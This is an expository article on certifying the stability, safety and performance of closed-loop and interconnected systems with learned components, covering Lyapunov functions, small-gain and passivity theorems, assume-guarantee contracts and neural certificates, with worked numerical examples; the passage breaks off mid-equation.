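# Control-theoretic certification of closed-loop and interconnected AI systems

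## What does a certificate for a feedback loop prove?

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that deals with steering a system by measuring it and acting on the measurements. A household thermostat, for example, switches a heater, the heater changes the room's temperature, and the temperature determines what the thermostat does next. Engineers call this circle a feedback loop, and they have known since the days of steam engines that a loop can oscillate or run out of control even when each of its parts works properly.

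Many loops of this kind now contain AI components. A neural network flies a drone and receives the drone's new position as its next input. A recommender system retrains on clicks that its own recommendations produced. An agent built on a language model runs a command and reads the output. Testing a component on one input at a time does not establish how the loop will behave over a thousand rounds. Control theorists address this with a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence proves that the loop behaves in a stated way. It is usually a function that satisfies an inequality at every state in some region.

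### The loop as one equation

The plant is the system under control, for instance a robot, a power grid or a population of users. Its state x is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. At step k the controller, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, turns the state into an action u(k) = π(x(k)), and the plant moves to x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)). Putting the first formula into the second gives the closed loop:

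x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))), or x(k+1) = g(x(k)) for short.

Nothing on the right-hand side can be chosen freely any more, so the starting state determines the whole future. A question about the controller is now a question about applying g repeatedly. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) use the same set-up, with noise and imperfect sensors added, in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on combining machine learning with control. They note that the designer may know f only in part, or not at all.

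An equilibrium is a state x* with g(x*) = x*, so a loop that starts there stays there unless disturbed. Stability describes how the loop behaves after a small disturbance, and it has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, a loop that starts close to the equilibrium stays close. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (2018) calls an equilibrium at zero stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x(0)‖ < δ implies ‖x(k)‖ < ε at all later steps. The stronger form, asymptotic stability, also requires that x(k) tend to x*. A frictionless pendulum hanging at rest has only the weaker property, because a small push leaves it swinging slightly forever.

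Convergence may also depend on where the loop starts. In the loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.5x(k)³, the state converges to zero from any start strictly between −1 and 1, stays at 1 if it starts there, and grows without limit if it starts at 1.1. The region of attraction of an equilibrium x* is the set of starts that lead to it, {x(0) : x(k) → x*}. For the equilibrium at zero in this example, it is the open interval from −1 to 1.

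### An accurate copy that fails

The plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) is unstable without control, since any deviation from zero grows by a fifth at each step. An expert applies u = −0.21x, which gives the loop x(k+1) = 0.99x(k), and the state converges to zero. A learned copy of the expert applies slightly weaker control, u = −0.19x, which gives x(k+1) = 1.01x(k), and the state diverges. Starting from 1, the state after 500 steps is about 0.007 under the expert and about 145 under the copy.

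A supervised-learning test would show little difference between the copy and the expert. On the states that the expert visits, the copy's action is never off by more than 0.02, and the error shrinks as the expert brings the state towards zero. A second copy, u = −0.23x, would get exactly the same score, but its loop, x(k+1) = 0.97x(k), converges faster than the expert's. The score therefore doesn't show whether a copy improves on the expert or diverges.

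Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) name two measures of a copy's error in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. The on-expert error is the sum of squared differences between the copy's actions and the expert's along the expert's trajectories. The trajectory error is the sum of squared distances between the two runs when each controller runs its own loop, with each step's contribution capped at 1. For the copy at −0.19 over 500 steps, the on-expert error is about 0.02 and the trajectory error is more than 450.

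The toy case is easier than it could be, because a learner that knew the expert's rule to be linear could recover the 0.21 from one clean demonstration. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the gap can persist even when the plant is smooth and stable without control and the expert is smooth, deterministic and stabilising. They construct a family of such problems on which any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns from expert data alone makes a larger error in execution than on expert data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

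In the proof, the learner faces two possible pairs of plant and expert, and the demonstrations do not reveal which pair is real. Each expert stabilises its own plant but destabilises the other. Applying zero input would be safe, because both plants settle by themselves, but it imitates the expert poorly. Any policy the learner picks as an imitation destabilises one of the two plants. In a simulation of this hard case, zero input and even random input performed worse than the learned policies at first but better than all of them by the end.

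The result has exceptions that matter in practice. It does not cover imitators that are non-smooth, that use more than the current state, or whose randomness depends strongly on the state. It also fails when the expert's demonstrations spread widely enough over the state space. If the plant may be unstable on its own, the exceptions for these types of imitator disappear, and exponential error is unavoidable for some problems whatever the algorithm. For discrete, text-like outputs, Simchowitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which error compounds at most polynomially in the horizon, so applying the exponential result to language models would need further argument.

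Roboticists already use two remedies that work through stability. The first is action chunking, in which the policy outputs several actions at once and executes them without observing the state in between. Zhang and colleagues show that this prevents errors from compounding exponentially when the plant is stable on its own. The second is adding noise to the expert's actions during data collection, so that the demonstrations also include small departures from the path and the expert's corrections.

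### Disturbances and the distance between trajectories

Real loops never run undisturbed. Take x(k+1) = 0.7x(k) + e(k), where e is any disturbance with |e| at most 0.05. Unrolling the equation gives

|x(k)| ≤ 0.7ᵏ |x(0)| + 0.05 / (1 − 0.7).

The first term is the effect of the initial state, which fades over time. The second is about 0.167, so the state ends up within roughly that distance of zero for any disturbance within the bound. Halving the bound halves the distance. This is input-to-state stability (ISS), which means that bounded disturbances produce bounded deviations that shrink as the disturbances do. In general, the deviation is at most β(‖x(0) − x*‖, k) + γ(largest disturbance so far), where β fades as k grows and γ is an increasing function that is zero at zero.

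Asymptotic stability alone does not determine how large that second term can be. The expert's loop from before, with factor 0.99, is stable and also has ISS, but a disturbance of 0.05 can push it as far as 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5 from zero.

ISS also explains why the copy failed. The copy's loop is the expert's loop plus a disturbance, x(k+1) = 0.99x(k) + e(k), where e(k) = 0.02x(k) is the imitation error. On the expert's data, that error never exceeds 0.02. If the same bound held at every state, ISS would keep the loop within 0.02/0.01 = 2 of zero in the long run. But the bound holds only for the states the expert visited, and the error grows as it pushes the state further from zero. A bound on a learned component's error is useful to a control theorist when it covers all the states the loop might reach.

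Contraction is a related property that compares trajectories with each other instead of with an equilibrium. The Lipschitz constant of g is the largest factor by which g can magnify a difference between two inputs, that is, the smallest L with ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) defines the loop as contracting if L ≤ ρ < 1. The distance between any two trajectories is then multiplied by at most ρ at each step. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (2024) uses the Banach contraction theorem to show that such a loop has exactly one equilibrium and converges to it exponentially fast from every starting point. Contraction is therefore stronger than stability. The cubic loop above is stable at zero but has three equilibria, so it is not contracting on the whole line.

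### The Lyapunov theorem

We can't follow every trajectory, because there are infinitely many. In the 1890s, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way around this. His method is to find a function V that works like an energy: it is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory. The version below is for loops that move in steps. It is close to the form in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on software that checks such conditions for neural networks.

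Let B be a closed, bounded box around x*, and let V be continuous on B, with V(x*) = 0 and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in B. Fix a level ρ > 0 and a rate κ between 0 and 1. Suppose that every x in B with V(x) < ρ satisfies

g(x) ∈ B and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

Then, once the loop's state is in the set S = {x ∈ B : V(x) < ρ}, it stays in S and converges to x*.

To prove this, let x be in S. By assumption g(x) is in B, and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) < ρ, so g(x) is also in S. Repeating this argument shows that a trajectory starting in S stays in S and that V(x(k)) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵏ V(x(0)), which tends to zero. To show that x(k) tends to x*, take any open ball around x*. The part of B outside the ball is closed and bounded, and V is continuous and positive there, so V has a minimum m > 0 on it. Once V(x(k)) drops below m, the state is inside the ball, and it stays there because V never increases along the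 trajectory.

A set that the loop never leaves, like S, is an invariant set, meaning that x ∈ S implies g(x) ∈ S. The theorem proves both invariance and convergence, and S is a certified part of the region of attraction.

V(x) = x² works for the expert's loop because V(g(x)) = 0.9801V(x). For the copy, the same function increases from every state except zero. For the cubic loop, V(x) = x² with ρ = 0.81 certifies the interval from −0.9 to 0.9, where V falls by at least 18 per cent per step. The true region extends to 1, but κ shrinks as ρ approaches 1. Certified regions are usually smaller than the true ones.

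A loop may still be stable when a candidate V fails. Consider two variables with a(k+1) = 0.5a(k) + 10b(k) and b(k+1) = 0.5b(k). The obvious choice, V = a² + b², fails because it rises from 1 to 100.25 in one step when the loop starts at a = 0, b = 1. But V = a² + 400b² falls by at least a quarter at every step from every state, so the loop is stable. Finding a V that works is much of the practical difficulty.

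### Why a million good runs are not a certificate

The condition is stated for "every x" because the proof uses the inequality at whatever state the trajectory reaches. If the inequality is not guaranteed at even one state, the proof fails for every trajectory that passes through that state.

Suppose an engineer simulates a million runs from random starts and all of them converge. This is good evidence. The engineer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in a million starts drawn in the same way would fail. But this bound doesn't cover starts chosen differently, and an opponent, a rare weather pattern or the loop's own dynamics may lead to exactly the states that random draws miss. A million points also cover a six-dimensional state space only as densely as a grid with ten points per axis. And because each simulation stops at some point, it can miss a slow failure. The faulty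 copy with factor 1.01, started at 0.01, has reached only 0.027 after 100 steps, which few people would flag as a failure.

A single bad state refutes a proposed certificate, so the procedure of Li and colleagues begins with a gradient-based search for a violation and stops if it finds one. Failing to find one doesn't prove the certificate, so the program then bounds the inequality over whole regions at a time. If the time limit runs out before it finishes, the answer is "unknown", meaning the certificate has been neither proved nor refuted.

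Testing is no less valuable than a certificate. A certificate is a theorem about the equation g, and if g misdescribes the robot, the theorem may not hold for it. A test on the hardware includes the real friction and delays, but only for the few states it visits.

### Stability, safety, performance, fairness

A proof that a loop converges does not prove that it is safe. In the loop with a and b, suppose a is a pressure that must stay below 5. From a = 0, b = 1, the pressure jumps to 10, stays there for one more step and then declines to zero, so the loop is stable but exceeds the pressure limit. A loop can also be safe without converging, as when a drone circles forever inside its permitted airspace.

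Safety in the control-theoretic sense means that the state satisfies given constraints at all future times. Schoellig and colleagues point out that a state can satisfy the constraints now and still lead unavoidably to a violation, as when a car is travelling at full speed a metre from a wall. Proving safety therefore requires an invariant set that lies wholly inside the constraints. Engineers often certify such a set with a barrier function, whose sign marks the safe set. Reinforcement-learning researchers often accept a weaker guarantee, which caps the expected total of violations but still permits some.

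Lyapunov's method can also bound performance costs, such as energy or tracking error. Let ℓ(x) be the cost of one step, and suppose that in a noisy loop V changes on average by at most −ℓ(x) + c per step. Since V is never negative, summing this inequality over N steps and dividing by N bounds the expected average cost by c + V(x(0))/N. The second term vanishes as N grows, so the long-run average cost is at most c.

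When the plant is a population, one may also want long-run fairness, for example that two people who differ only in their starting point receive the same treatment on average over time. This kind of fairness rests on ergodicity, which means that a random loop converges to the same long-run distribution wherever it starts. A loop can hold every aggregate figure steady and still keep individuals in their starting positions permanently.

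Each of these proofs covers only the variables in the model. If a robot arm's modelled state consists of joint angles and speeds, a certificate covers the arm's motion but not the hand of a person standing nearby, unless the hand's position is also part of x. If a recommender's modelled state is its click rate, that rate can be stable while users become increasingly unhappy.

### Control theory as a foundation for AI safety

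Several researchers want to make these methods a general basis for AI safety. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) observe that most current safety analyses are specific to one method or application, whereas control engineers use the same definitions of stability and robustness across applications. They propose a similar approach for learned systems, which they call "data control". They concede that systems theory does not transfer directly, because AI systems are described differently and have a broader scope.

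Their definition of stability leaves out distance from an equilibrium, which Lyapunov's function measures. It treats the AI system's input-output behaviour as a probability distribution P(t) and measures the change between successive steps by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The system counts as stable if this change never increases, except when outside circumstances shift. Suppose a system's output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a centre that moves up by 0.1 at every step. The divergence is 0.005 each time, so the system counts as stable even though its output drifts off to infinity. The divergence measures only how fast the distribution changes.

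Ullrich and colleagues also hold that components without internal memory, among which they count attention-based transformers, can be studied under static conditions. That is reasonable for a component that only observes, but not for one whose output affects its input. The copied controller u = −0.19x has no memory, yet its fault appears only in the loop, where the plant's current state depends on its earlier states.

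Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal optimal control should be central to alignment research because empirical evaluations of particular models guarantee nothing beyond the test conditions. He divides the possible points of intervention into ten layers, from physical hardware up to regulation, and expects that high-probability bounds will often be more practical than absolute ones for systems as random as language models. His criticism of testing is fair, but formal control requires a model of the system being controlled, and he acknowledges that the one in his worked example is simple. It treats the network's weights as the state, the optimiser's updates as the control action, and a safety metric such as a toxicity score as a fixed linear function of the weights plus noise. A proof that the score stays under a threshold would hold for that linear function, but nobody has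 shown that a language model's toxicity depends on its weights linearly.

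## When do guarantees for the parts add up to a guarantee for the whole?

A Lyapunov function becomes harder to find as the loop grows. For a platoon of a hundred trucks with three state variables each, the function would have 300 variables, and replacing one truck would mean starting the search again. Engineers would rather prove a property of each truck separately and derive the platoon's stability from those proofs.

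Proving that each part is stable doesn't prove that the whole is stable. For example, a component with state x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.4u(k) and output y(k) = x(k) halves its state at every step when it has no input. A second component has no memory and multiplies its input by 1.3. If each receives the other's output, the state follows x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.4 · 1.3x(k) = 1.02x(k), and the loop diverges. To prove that a loop is stable, one also has to know how strongly each component reacts to its input.

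### Gain and the small-gain theorem

Let the size of a signal u, written ‖u‖, be the square root of the sum of u(k)² over all steps. The gain of a component that starts at rest is the smallest number γ such that ‖y‖ ≤ γ‖u‖ for every input u, where y is the output. The first component above has gain 0.8, because a long constant input of 1 brings its state to 0.8 and no other input gives a larger ratio ‖y‖/‖u‖. The second has gain 1.3.

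Now join two components with gains γ₁ and γ₂, and add an outside signal d to the input of the first, so that u₁ = d + y₂ and u₂ = y₁. Then

‖u₁‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + ‖y₂‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + γ₂‖y₁‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + γ₁γ₂‖u₁‖.

If γ₁γ₂ < 1, moving the last term to the left gives ‖u₁‖ ≤ ‖d‖/(1 − γ₁γ₂), and therefore

‖y₁‖ ≤ γ₁‖d‖/(1 − γ₁γ₂).

This is the small-gain theorem. Moving the term is valid only if ‖u₁‖ is finite, which is part of what we want to prove. So we first sum only up to some step T, where everything is finite, and then let T grow, since the bound does not depend on T.

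With gains of 0.8 and 1.1, the product is 0.88, and the response to the outside signal is at most 0.8/(1 − 0.88), or about 6.7, times the signal's size. No smaller bound follows from the gains alone, because a loop with these gains can respond this strongly. If the second component multiplies by 1.1, the loop is x(k+1) = 0.94x(k) + 0.4d(k), and a constant d of 1 drives the state to 0.4/0.06, or about 6.7.

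If the second component's gain rises from 1.1 to 1.3, the product of the gains is 1.04, so the theorem no longer applies. The loop at the start of this discussion has these gains and diverges, but a loop can fail the small-gain test and still be stable. If the second component multiplies by −1.3 instead, its gain is still 1.3, but the loop becomes x(k+1) = −0.02x(k), and x is close to zero after one step.

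The gain of a nonlinear component may depend on the size of its input. Control theorists then replace the number γ with an increasing function, and the condition becomes γ₁(γ₂(r)) < r for every r > 0, with an extra margin in some versions of the theorem. The function γ in the definition of input-to-state stability (ISS) is such a gain.

### Passivity and stored energy

The loops with 1.3 and −1.3 differ only in a sign, and a gain carries no information about signs. Passivity does. Think of the input as a force on a mechanical part and of the output as the part's velocity, so that their product uy is the power flowing in. A component is passive if its stored energy V never rises by more than the energy it receives. Writing x⁺ for the next state, this means

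V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ uy,

where V is zero at rest and never negative. Springs and masses are passive, and so are circuits of resistors, capacitors and coils.

Join two passive components so that u₁ = d − y₂ and u₂ = y₁, and add their inequalities. The total energy V₁ + V₂ changes by at most

(d − y₂)y₁ + y₁y₂ = dy₁.

The terms in y₁y₂ cancel because any energy one component loses goes to the other. Without an outside signal, the total energy cannot rise. This argument doesn't depend on the gains, so they can be arbitrarily large. If friction also dissipates energy at every state except rest, V₁ + V₂ is a Lyapunov function and the loop converges.

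The minus sign in front of y₂ is essential, but it is not enough if a component's output responds a step late, because such a component cannot be passive. When it starts from rest, its first output is zero, so uy is zero whatever the input, but the input still raises the stored energy. The component with gain 0.8 has such a delay. If the other component multiplies by −4, the loop is x(k+1) = −1.1x(k), which diverges despite the minus sign. Digital controllers that act on the previous measurement have the same problem.

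In 1972 the control theorist Jan Willems generalised the energy argument by allowing any function s(u, y) in place of uy. A component is dissipative if some storage function V ≥ 0, with V(0) = 0, satisfies

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ s(u, y)

for every state and input. The function s is the supply rate. In continuous time, the rate of change of V takes the place of the difference.

Setting s = uy gives passivity. Setting s = γ²u² − y² gives a gain of at most γ, because summing the inequality from rest yields ‖y‖² ≤ γ²‖u‖². The small-gain theorem then follows from the same bookkeeping as the passivity result, except that the second component's storage gets a weight λ. With no outside signal, V₁ + λV₂ changes by at most

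(λγ₂² − 1)y₁² + (γ₁² − λ)y₂².

For gains of 0.8 and 1.1, both brackets are negative for any λ between 0.64 and about 0.83. For gains of 0.8 and 1.3, no λ works, because it would have to be both above 0.64 and below 0.59.

### Networks and the gain matrix

For more than two components, collect the gains in a matrix Γ whose entry γᵢⱼ bounds the effect of component j on component i. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, proved the general theorem for ISS components. When the gains are plain numbers, the main step is short. Let w list the sizes of the components' signals and v the contributions from outside, including the starting states. The component bounds then give w ≤ Γw + v, entry by entry, and substituting this into itself again and again gives

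w ≤ v + Γv + Γ²v + Γ³v + …

The sum is finite for every v exactly when the spectral radius of Γ is below one. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of Γ's eigenvalues, and it measures how fast vectors grow when multiplied repeatedly by Γ. With two components it equals the square root of γ₁γ₂, so the condition is again γ₁γ₂ < 1.

Three components that each receive the other two with gain 0.4 have a spectral radius of 0.8 and pass the test. An outside contribution of size 1 at each of them produces signals of size at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Adding a fourth component of the same kind raises the spectral radius to 1.2, so the test fails, even though the existing gains are unchanged and the two gains in each pair multiply to only 0.16. A hundred such components would pass only if every gain were below about 0.01.

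Here too, the failure may or may not be real. If each of the four components outputs 0.4 times the sum of the others' last outputs, the total grows by a fifth at every step. But with some choices of plus and minus signs for the links, the vector of the four outputs shrinks to about 0.69 of its length at each step.

For nonlinear gains, Dashkovskiy and colleagues require that Γ(s) ≥ s not hold for any nonzero list of signal levels s, again with a margin. This means that the components cannot sustain any nonzero set of levels through their effects on one another. *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (2009) also constructs a Lyapunov function for the whole network, and applies the condition to a neural network written as a system of coupled equations, each ISS.

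### Searching for the right supply rate

Gain and passivity are two of many possible supply rates, and which one is useful depends on the rest of the network. Murat Arcak, a control theorist, and his collaborators use an optimisation program to select the supply rate. The IEEE Control Systems Society's *Compositional certification of stability, performance, and safety for interconnected systems* describes how his approach replaces a subsystem's detailed model with its dissipativity property, turning one intractable problem into many moderate ones. *Networks of Dissipative Systems* (Arcak, Meissen and Packard, 2016) is a book-length treatment.

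Meissen, Lessard and colleagues (2014), in *Compositional Performance Certification of Interconnected Systems using ADMM*, search over all quadratic supply rates, which are weighted sums of squares and products of the inputs and outputs. Each component must be dissipative with respect to its own supply rate, and after substituting in the wiring, the sum of these supply rates must not exceed the one the engineer wants to prove for the network. The sum of the components' storage functions is then a storage function for the whole network.

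The program alternates between the two conditions. For each component, it starts with a proposed supply rate and searches for the nearest one that the component provably satisfies. A central step then searches for the nearest set of supply rates that would prove the network property, using the wiring but not the components' inner dynamics. These become the new proposals, and a correction term accumulates the remaining difference between the two sets of supply rates. If a solution exists, the rounds converge to one, although sometimes only in the limit.

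In one test, Meissen and colleagues joined 50 weakly damped oscillators. Each is passive, but with friction of 0.05 its gain is about 10. The random wiring was also strong, so the small-gain theorem could not certify the network. But every link had a return link with the opposite sign, so the energy terms cancel as they do for a pair. The program certified all 100 random networks within 65 rounds, without being given any indication that passivity would work. In a different family of nonlinear systems, searching directly for a sum of storage functions became intractable beyond 6 components, while the alternating method handled 200.

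The platoon example in the same work is closer to the case of learned components. Twenty vehicles adjust their speeds according to the distances to their neighbours, and the rule that turns distance into acceleration can be any increasing function that takes all real values. For every such rule, the gain from a force on the last vehicle to the first vehicle's speed is at most 0.71. The largest gain found in a search over linear rules was 0.49, so the bound may be somewhat loose. None of the controllers was a neural network, but the proof would cover one that computes an increasing function taking all real values.

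Meissen and colleagues prove that, for linear components and under mild conditions on the wiring, the method loses nothing compared with a direct search for a sum of quadratic storage functions. But such sums can still give loose bounds. In a loop of two simple linear filters with a true gain of 0.862, no choice of quadratic supply rates gives an upper bound below 1. Integral quadratic constraints, which also capture how a component responds at different frequencies, give a bound of 0.863.

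### Contracts between components

Software engineers have a more general way to divide up a proof: they give each component a contract. The contract consists of an assumption about the component's inputs and a guarantee about its outputs, and the component must meet the guarantee only while the assumption holds.

Suppose the second component in the earlier pair multiplies its input by 1.1 and the outside signal stays within ±0.12. The first component's contract is that inputs within ±1 lead to outputs within ±0.8. This contract holds from any starting state within ±0.8, because 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.4 · 1 = 0.8. The second component's contract is that inputs within ±0.8 lead to outputs within ±0.88. The wiring meets the first contract's assumption, because the first component's input is the outside signal plus the second component's output, and its magnitude is therefore at most 0.12 + 0.88 = 1.

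The two guarantees can rely on each other without circularity because the first component's output at step k depends only on earlier inputs. Its guarantee at step 0 therefore establishes the second component's assumption at step 0, which in turn establishes the first component's guarantee at step 1, and so on. If every component in the loop responded instantly, this argument would have no first step.

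*Contract composition for dynamical control systems* (Sharf, Besselink and Johansson, 2024) develops contracts of this type for arbitrary networks. A contract's assumptions about a component's input may depend on the component's earlier outputs, which is necessary when there is feedback. For example, an automated car's contract may assume that a human driver will change lanes only when the two cars are not side by side. One contract refines another if it assumes less and guarantees more, so a supplier can replace a part with one that meets a stricter contract without anyone repeating the rest of the proof. For contracts made of linear inequalities, linear programs can check whether the component contracts imply the network's contract, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of components.

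Dissipativity can prove some safety requirements. If the total storage cannot rise above some level, the state stays in the region where storage is at or below that level, and the system is safe if that region lies inside the permitted set. Sharf and colleagues' statement that dissipativity "cannot be used for safety" therefore seems too strong, and Arcak and colleagues include safety in the subtitle of their book. But the rule about changing lanes doesn't have this form, and contracts are better suited to requirements like it.

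In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) require a certificate for the wiring diagram as well as for each component. The diagram is certified if the components' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply every component's assumption, and if the components' guarantees also imply the guarantee for the whole. Capucci and Myers prove that certified components in a certified diagram always form a certified system, and they extend this rule from safe sets to Lyapunov functions for ISS. They develop the algebra but not practical software.

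### Platoons and string stability

A platoon where each truck reacts only to the one in front has no loops, so its gain matrix has nonzero entries only below the diagonal and its spectral radius is zero. The platoon therefore passes the test whatever the gains. This agrees with the earliest composition result for ISS, that a chain of ISS components is ISS. But if each truck amplifies the speed changes of the one ahead by a factor of 1.1, a disturbance at the front is about 117 times as large 50 trucks later. Small speed changes that grow in this way become stop-and-go waves on motorways.

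A platoon is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they travel along the chain. It can satisfy ISS at every length without being string stable, because the ISS bound may get worse with each added truck. The same difficulty arises in infinite networks. *Input-to-state stability of distributed parameter systems* (2023) reports that some small-gain conditions that suffice for finite networks fail for infinite ones, even linear ones. For exponentially stable components with linear gains, it is enough that the infinite network's gain operator has a spectral radius below one. *Nonlinear small-gain theorems for input-to-state stability of infinite interconnections* (Mironchenko, Kawan and Glück, 2020) generalises this condition to nonlinear gains. An infinite chain of the trucks above fails the linear condition because its spectral radius is 1.1, although every finite piece of the chain has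 a spectral radius of zero.

### Learning the certificates

Researchers have also used neural networks to find the components' Lyapunov functions, which the theorems do not provide. *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks* (2020) uses the small-gain structure to represent a Lyapunov function by a network with one part per subsystem, so each part has only a few inputs.

*Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (Zhang, Xiu and colleagues, 2023) trains controllers together with the certificates. Each subsystem i gets a controller that uses only its own state, and a function Vᵢ that must fall whenever it is at least as large as a reduced copy χ(Vⱼ) of every neighbour's function, where χ(a) < a for all a > 0. This is enough for the whole network because the largest Vᵢ at any moment exceeds all the reduced copies, so it must be falling, and the maximum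 over the network falls with it.

Because the condition involves only a subsystem and its neighbours, a certificate can carry over to a larger network. The same inequalities hold if every neighbourhood in the new network looks like one in the old. Zhang and colleagues trained controllers on 5 trucks and on 4 drones, then ran them on 100 of each without further training. Tracking errors in the large networks were up to 75 per cent lower than those of reinforcement-learning controllers. On one of the small tasks, which involved five microgrids, a centralised reinforcement-learning method with a Lyapunov function did better.

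These experiments did not prove stability, because the training procedure penalised violations only at sampled states and no program checked the states in between. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the learned functions candidates. Their method also requires known equations for the subsystems.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, add the missing check and aim at string stability. Their condition is

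Vᵢ(xᵢ(k+1)) ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼVⱼ(xⱼ(k)) + ψ‖dᵢ(k)‖,

where the sum runs over component i and its neighbours, dᵢ is the disturbance on component i, and the gains in each sum add up to at most 1 − ε. If V(k) is the largest of the Vᵢ at step k and D the largest disturbance, then V(k+1) ≤ (1 − ε)V(k) + ψD, and therefore

V(k) ≤ (1 − ε)ᵏV(0) + ψD/ε.

The bound does not depend on the number of components, so with the same ε and ψ it holds for a platoon of any length. A few vehicles could still amplify a disturbance, making their error larger than that of the vehicle ahead, as long as the largest deviation stays under the bound.

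A verification program checks the inequality for each component over its whole operating region. When it finds a violation, nearby points are added to the training data and training resumes. The procedure also works when the dynamics are known only through a learned model, if the inequality holds by a large enough margin to cover the model's error.

Proofs for large networks are practical because components with the same dynamics and the same kind of neighbourhood can share one certificate, which needs checking only once. The table gives the mean times that Zhou and colleagues report.

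| System | Components | Verification | Training and verification | Without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle platoon | 10 | 41 s | 1,108 s | 1,773 s |
| Vehicle platoon | 50 | 47 s | 1,108 s | not finished in 4 hours |
| Drone formation | 20 | 791 s | 1,210 s | not finished in 4 hours |
| Microgrid | 50 | 614 s | 1,051 s | not finished in 4 hours |

Going from 10 vehicles to 50 adds almost no verification work, since the additional vehicles repeat neighbourhoods that the program has already checked. A platoon of 50 different trucks would not have this advantage, although a further theorem covers components whose parameters vary within a range. The theorem on reuse also has a gap. As stated, it requires a one-to-one map from the new system's components into those of the verified system, which would rule out a larger new system. The neighbourhood-by-neighbourhood argument of Zhang and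 colleagues doesn't have this restriction, and a similar argument should work here.

In simulation, Zhou and colleagues made the speed of a platoon's leader oscillate once every 15 seconds and measured the largest ratio between one vehicle's speed error and that of the vehicle ahead. A ratio above 1 means the error grew from one vehicle to the next. With oscillations of 4 metres per second, the original reinforcement-learning controller looked almost acceptable, with a ratio of 1.001, compared with 0.995 for the 2023 method and 0.993 for the new one. At 7 metres per second, the ratio rose to 4.61 for the original controller and 1.12 for the 2023 method but stayed at 0.993 for the new one.

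### What composition requires

All of these proofs require a complete map of which components affect which. An overlooked link adds an entry to the gain matrix, and the fourth component above showed that a small change can be enough to fail the test. *From Dissipativity Property to Data-Driven GAS Certificate of Degree-One Homogeneous Networks* (2025) relaxes this requirement by constructing storage functions from data when both the subsystems and their connections are unknown. But it covers only networks in which scaling the state scales the next state by the same factor, and its demonstration uses a model of room temperatures. In a community of language-model agents that choose whom to message, the connections may change from one step to the next.

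Every component also needs a bound, including the ones that nobody designed. In the platoon of Zhou and colleagues, a car-following formula represents the human drivers, and the proof does not cover a real driver who brakes differently unless the margin for model error covers the difference. The Lipschitz constant bounds the gain of a neural network that has no memory and maps zero to zero. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid bound, but often a very loose one. This is a reason to use quadratic constraints on the activation functions or to train networks that are dissipative by design.

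Finally, the bound must hold for the inputs that the component will actually receive. For example, a memoryless component with input u and output 0.5u + 0.5u³ has a gain of at most 0.625 for inputs within ±0.5. If a second component returns 1.1 times that output one step later, and an outside signal is added, the product of the gains is about 0.69, well below the small-gain limit of 1. But the 0.625 bound holds only while the input stays within ±0.5, and the small-gain calculation guarantees this only for outside signals up to 0.5 · (1 − 0.6875), or about 0.156. A constant outside signal of 0.16 makes the loop diverge.

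## How can bounds on its activation functions prove a neural controller stable?

A neural network repeatedly multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix, adds constants, and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to each entry. Two common activation functions are tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Apart from the activation functions, the network is linear, so control theorists treat it as a linear system connected to many simple nonlinear components, one per neuron.

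Control theorists have studied linear systems with a nonlinear component in the loop since the 1940s. They replace the component with an inequality that its input and output always satisfy, then prove stability for every component that satisfies it. If the inequality is quadratic, it is called a quadratic constraint (QC), and a computer can search for the proof by solving a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimisation problem over matrices.

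### A loop with one neuron

Take the loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.9 tanh(x(k)), in which a single neuron stabilises an unstable plant. The graph of w = tanh(x) lies between the lines w = 0 and w = x, so every input and output satisfy

w(x − w) ≥ 0.

The area between two such lines is called a sector. Inside this one, w = sx for some s between 0 and 1, and the loop becomes x(k+1) = (1.2 − 0.9s)x(k). The factor in brackets ranges from 0.3 to 1.2. The constraint can't prove the loop stable, because it allows s = 0 at every step, which would make the state grow by 20% each time.

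For the real tanh, s is close to 0 only when the input is large. For |x| ≤ 1, s is at least tanh(1), or about 0.76, so the factor is between 0.3 and about 0.51. The state therefore shrinks and stays in the interval, and the bound remains valid at the next step. The same argument works for |x| ≤ r as long as tanh(r)/r exceeds 2/9, which holds for r up to just under 4.5. The real loop has a second equilibrium at that limit and diverges from larger starting states, so with one neuron the local sector bound certifies the full region of attraction.

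An SDP would find this proof in a slightly different form. It looks for a number λ ≥ 0 such that

(1.2x − 0.9w)² − x² + λ(w − 0.76x)(x − w) < 0

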